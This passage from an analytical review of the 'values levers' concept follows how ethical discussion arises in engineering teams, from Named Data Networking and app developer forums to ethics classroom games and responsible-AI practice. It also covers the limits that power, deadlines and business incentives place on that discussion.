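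Building ethical reflection into everyday practice, as values levers do, may be easier to sustain than employing an advocate. But a team whose members share an assumption may never think to question it. The remaining option relies on what Huff and colleagues call moral exemplars, computing professionals whose peers nominate them for long-term ethical leadership. They can make ethical judgements as part of their technical decisions, and Shilton and Anderson think universities could train more of them. Few graduate programmes in computing currently require a full course in ethics.

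Shilton and Anderson conclude that teams need to combine these arrangements. Users know what matters to them, advocates know about earlier debates and conflicts, and designers have to take responsibility for what they make. They see advocates as experts in the wider discussion of values, not as authorities on which values are correct. The Personal Data Vault project combined these arrangements only in part. An advocate and engineers worked closely on it, but users do not appear in Shilton's account of how the team translated its principles into features.

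Combining the arrangements also does not settle who decides when people disagree. A team could include users, an advocate and conscientious engineers, and still have no rule for what to do if the users reject a feature that the engineers need for their research. Muller raised a related problem in 2014, warning that researchers can mix their own values with those they attribute to other people. An advocate who speaks for absent users can do this without noticing. *Eight grand challenges for value sensitive design from the 2016 Lorentz workshop* (Friedman, Harbers and colleagues, 2021) included accounting for power and deciding which values take priority among the problems the field still had to work on.

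## Using the idea in other teams, from internet engineering to responsible AI

Shilton's second field site was Named Data Networking (NDN), an academic project to design an alternative to the Internet Protocol. On the current internet, a computer requests data from a particular machine, but in NDN it requests the data by name, and any machine with a copy can send it. The data carries a digital signature so the recipient can check who produced it.

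The US National Science Foundation gave the ten-campus project more than $13.5 million over seven years and encouraged the team to consider the political and ethical consequences of its work. Shilton gave talks on values, interviewed the engineers and wrote papers with them. A council of outside experts also led discussions at meetings twice a year. In *Engaging Values Despite Neutrality*, Shilton reports that both efforts struggled, and that the engineers discussed values less often than the engineers at CENS had.

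Shilton observed the team from 2011 to 2014 and interviewed nine project leaders, two students and two staff members. Her notes and recordings covered about fifty hours, much less than she had collected at CENS. This time a graduate student coded the material with her, so the analysis depended less on her own judgement.

### Imagined uses and early prototypes

Some discussions of values began when the engineers imagined a specific use of the network. One project leader was working on ways for cars to share live traffic information. Cars lose contact with each other, so the network needs rules for which data to send first while a connection lasts. Shilton counts this as a discussion of equity and says it influenced later conversations about congestion. But the project leader described his aim as getting as much information as possible through the bottleneck. That is closer to efficiency, so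 the link to equity may be partly Shilton's interpretation.

Prototypes raised privacy concerns more directly. To test a video application, the team asked members to set up webcams in their offices. One staff member had high-school interns in his office and realised that NDN would copy their images onto servers across the network. He wondered whether he needed a sign telling visitors that they waived their rights by coming in. He apparently moved the camera later, since he spoke of pointing it into the room as something he used to do. That would have protected the interns, but the network was still designed to copy data widely.

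Other prototypes raised questions about security. A student's file-sharing program led several project leaders to build their own version and work on how users could prove their identity. When the team tried to control theatre lighting over NDN, it found that the design protected published data but not necessarily two-way commands.

A legal scholar attached to the project also gave a talk on how the US government wiretaps the internet. The engineers then debated whether their design should support wiretapping law, and several said discussions like this had made them aware of surveillance. In all these cases, Shilton describes new conversations and lines of research, but no resulting change to the protocol.

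### Distance, delay and claims of neutrality

NDN's engineers had fewer chances to talk than those at CENS, who shared a laboratory. In *Making space for values*, Shilton and Koepfler (2013) found that face-to-face retreats encouraged the team to work across disciplines and discuss moral values, while remote communication tended to constrain such discussions. But formal presentations took up most of the time at the retreats and left little room for casual conversation. Shilton and Koepfler recommended scenarios and demonstrations, which a team can use in person or remotely.

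Scenarios were an unreliable remedy. When Shilton or the council asked which features of NDN might help a government wiretap people, one project leader replied that the team could hardly do anything if it had to consider every possible consequence. In her article on neutrality, Shilton recommends giving engineers direct experience of a technology wherever possible, instead of asking them to imagine its effects.

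Testing applications early was hard at NDN because the team first had to write complex routing protocols and a code library. The file-sharing prototype arrived in the third year of funding, after the team had made important decisions about routing and data names. Early applications also lacked the security features of a real system, and one project leader said that trying them had not been an eye-opener.

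Many of the engineers believed ethical questions belonged elsewhere. "This is not an NDN problem; it's an applications problem," one project leader said. Yet people who called the network neutral also argued heatedly about whether it could resist government surveillance. Shilton came to see their claims of neutrality as partly expressing another value, interoperability, the ability of different systems to work together. Internet architects have long tried to keep the core of the network simple and leave other functions to applications, so building privacy or control into the core goes against that principle.

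The engineers had a point, because people's privacy also depends on applications, business models and the law. But the team still had to make some choices itself. Its members disagreed about using standard time stamps, which would make the network more secure but would depend on every machine being able to get the standard time. They also disagreed about basing data names on existing institutions, which would make sources easier to trust but could also make it easier to favour data from powerful organisations.

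Shilton concluded that "lever" was a poor metaphor for this kind of work because it suggests uncovering values in a fairly well-defined design, whereas NDN's engineers had to connect many possible users and settings. She preferred the philosopher Andrew Feenberg's term "praxis", meaning lived experience of the social nature of technology. Her practical advice changed less. She still wanted engineers to test their own systems and work within real constraints.

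### Privacy in app developers' forums

Mobile app developers are closer to their users than network architects are, but many work independently and have no laboratory or weekly meeting. Shilton and Greene (2017), in *Linking Platforms, Practices, and Developer Ethics*, looked for levers in two online forums, one for iOS and one for Android. They searched for threads that mentioned privacy and had at least two replies, and found 155 suitable results on the iOS forum and 485 on the Android forum. They analysed every third Android result. They then looked for work practices that had prompted the discussions.

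For iOS developers, the most common trigger for discussing privacy was getting an app into Apple's store. When one developer complained that Apple had rejected his call-recording app, a forum regular told him he should have expected it. Discussions of privacy peaked in 2011, soon after Apple published its review guidelines. Shilton and Greene think they then declined because developers could find the answers in old threads.

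Google did not have such a strict review, and Android developers discussed privacy for other reasons. Users asked for new features or questioned the permissions that apps requested, and some developers promoted privacy to make their products stand out. On both platforms, developers also raised privacy when they considered using analytics or sharing data with outside companies.

At least one of these discussions changed a product. A parent asked why a children's painting app needed the child's location and the parent's account data, and the developer replied that an updated version had removed the unnecessary permissions. The evidence is the developer's own post, but it is more specific than most evidence from NDN. In another thread, users objected to an app that used a data connection to count them. The developer agreed to let the app use wifi, which spared users' data plans, but kept the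 tracking.

Shilton and Greene also cite 2015 tests by Zang and colleagues, in which 49% of Android apps and 25% of iOS apps shared personally identifying information. Yet Android developers had a wider range of reasons to discuss privacy and came up with more creative solutions. Shilton and Greene believe that Apple's baseline requirements explain why fewer iOS apps shared this information. The platforms differ in other ways too, so the comparison cannot establish the cause, but it is a reason not to judge privacy protection by the quality of developers' discussions.

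Shilton and Greene acknowledge that searching for the word "privacy" also excluded most projects whose developers never thought about privacy. Forum members are not a design team, so their agreement does not commit anyone to changing an app.

### Levers as a classroom exercise

Shilton, Heidenblad and colleagues drew on the forum study to create an online teaching simulation, described in *Role-Playing Computer Ethics* (2020). Students move a health app from a permissive platform called Robot to a stricter one called Fruit. They play members of the development team, such as a project manager or a user experience designer, and have to agree on a privacy policy and the technical changes it requires. As they work, they receive messages from fictional colleagues, such as a marketing director who proposes sharing data with an insurance company and a head of legal who worries about data breaches.

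Running the simulation took a lot of work and money, so the researchers also made a board game that can be played in a single class. Players decide together what data to collect and who will receive it. Each decision adds to or reduces their "developer time" or "user trust", and they lose if either runs out. Players also have conflicting secret objectives. The game includes some commercial pressure, but it penalises a loss of trust more reliably than the market does, since a real company can profit from data its users do not know it has.

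The researchers ran the online version in five undergraduate classes and the board game in two classes and two professional workshops. They evaluated both versions with a questionnaire and a test of moral sensitivity before and after the exercise. Students reported more interest in ethical issues in technology and considered the role-playing relevant to their technical courses. The researchers did not mention any improvement on the moral sensitivity test in their summary of results. The students only planned changes to a fictional app, so the exercise could not show whether they would protect privacy in a real one.

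### Levers in responsible AI

Responsible AI is work inside organisations to make AI products meet ethical aims such as fairness, privacy and transparency. For *It is currently hodgepodge*, Varanasi and Goyal (2023) interviewed 23 people doing this work at ten organisations. They included engineers, designers, product managers and policy staff, and fifteen worked at large companies. The interviews ran from April to June 2022, before the release of ChatGPT.

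Varanasi and Goyal identified ten "value levers", described as "creative activities meant to engage individuals in value conversations". Some were close to routine product work. At one startup, for instance, engineers had to fill in a model card, a standard form that recorded how they had built a model and what population they had used. The card helped colleagues in other roles notice values the team had missed.

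Other levers were special events. An engineer on a healthcare project in India arranged visits to the communities that would use the system, which helped quieter colleagues share their values and brought social justice into the discussion. Some companies offered "office hours", where teams could take a disagreement to an expert. One expert gave the example of a woman who keeps seeing content about babies after a miscarriage. Even a good explanation of why the system chose that content could hurt her.

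A user experience researcher asked colleagues to argue for the values of people in other roles before agreeing on a short list. Diversity and inclusion caused the most disagreement. The researcher also showed the team clips of users describing painful experiences, and checked that the stories were representative because showing an unusual one would be manipulative. This was sensible, since a moving story can produce agreement even when it is misleading.

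Varanasi and Goyal relied on participants' accounts of what helped, and did not follow any product to see whether these activities changed it. A recruitment agency had selected participants with experience of responsible AI. The researchers concluded that the levers had helped people make progress, but that practitioners had mostly discovered them by luck.

### What the term now covers

Shilton's later, narrower definition excludes interventions, so panels, role-plays and office hours do not fit it. Her survey of the field, *Values and Ethics in Human-Computer Interaction* (2018), has separate sections for values levers, values advocates and toolkits for designers. But she does not always keep to the distinction. She and her colleagues list pressure from leaders as a lever in their account of the simulation, and she treated the wiretapping talk at NDN as one too.

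The broader meaning of "values lever" is useful for teams whose routine work offers few openings to discuss values. NDN's engineers waited years for a prototype, but they could have heard from a legal scholar at any time. Planned activities can also involve people who would otherwise have no part in development, such as the communities in India.

But the idea explains less if it also covers special events, such as meetings about values. G.'s change of mind about privacy was interesting because it came from a routine test. It is less surprising that a meeting about values leads people to discuss values. Calling both levers makes it harder to ask whether ordinary practices work better than special events, which a company with little time for either would want to know. Special events also need an organiser and are easy to cancel before a deadline, whereas a team has to test its software anyway.

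### Power, deadlines and business incentives

Both ordinary practices and special events can fail if the people who discuss a problem have no power to fix it. *Towards Creating Infrastructures for Values and Ethics Work* (Wong, 2025) describes Francine, who worked on user experience at a large software company. She and her colleagues learned that a client who wanted help with its software was involved in harming migrant families. Francine and a co-worker drafted a letter of objection. Her manager was supportive, but a senior executive told them, in effect, to do their jobs. The company hired a contractor to help the client instead.

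Wong uses the case mainly to criticise ethics toolkits that assume designers can make different decisions, and cites Shilton's levers as evidence that social conditions matter. But the case also challenges Shilton's account. Francine had already recognised the issue and had some support, so more discussion within her team would probably not have changed the outcome. Green (2021), introducing *Technology Ethics in Action*, argues more broadly that technology ethics focuses too narrowly on engineers and design, which lets companies absorb it into their business and call themselves ethical without changing much.

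The interviews by Varanasi and Goyal contain several examples of such limits. One team was building a model to automate street lighting and wanted to prioritise high-crime areas for safety. The client objected that people there would vandalise the lights again and repairs would pile up. The team's request went into a backlog, and they stopped pursuing it. An engineer at a large technology company said that discussions of values probably happened "above my pay grade", and that the ethics had been cleared by the time a project reached them.

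Time was another constraint. One practitioner described having a month or two to finish this work, so teams began with privacy, which they already understood, before moving on to fairness or explainability. If concerns about fairness came up late, teams could have to collect new data and rebuild the model. Much of the extra work fell to volunteers whose organisations did not always recognise it as part of their jobs, and two participants described people giving it up.

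Even a successful discussion can serve the company's interests more than the public's. A research director who supported work on explainable AI worried that companies would use explanations to persuade people to trust and buy their software, whether or not it was trustworthy.

Some levers can be enforced. Apple can keep an app out of its store, which gives developers a financial reason to take its privacy rules seriously. Shilton and Greene suggest that platform companies could use this power to encourage more ethical debate. The disadvantage is that the platform also defines the value being enforced. They had earlier found that iOS developers mostly adopted Apple's view of privacy, which relies on notifying users and getting their consent. A similar rule inside Francine's company would have needed approval from executives like the one who dismissed her objection.

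Varanasi and Goyal propose a "middle-out" approach, in which management formally supports work that volunteers have started. This would address the problem of unpaid extra effort, but they found no organisation that already worked this way and say researchers still need to test it.

Wong recommends changing the conditions design teams work under, including company review processes, performance evaluations, industry standards and laws. Some evidence suggests this can help. Deng and colleagues found that privacy impact assessments, which data protection laws often require, gave employees a chance to raise fairness issues as well. An assessment required by law is also harder for a manager to cancel than a workshop.

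Smaller activities can prepare people to use such opportunities. In *Ethics Pathways*, Cha, Pillai and Wong (2024) designed an exercise in which researchers map an ethical problem they have faced, using cards for decisions and obstacles and pawns for the people involved. Wong points out that the exercise helps participants identify the support they need but does not provide it. Similarly, Widder and colleagues found that an ethics game for technology companies was unlikely to change products directly but could help employees find allies.

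Wong also warns that speaking up can be risky for employees with insecure finances or immigration status, and that some may be safer if their ethical work stays out of sight. This is hard to reconcile with values levers, which depend on people raising concerns in front of colleagues.
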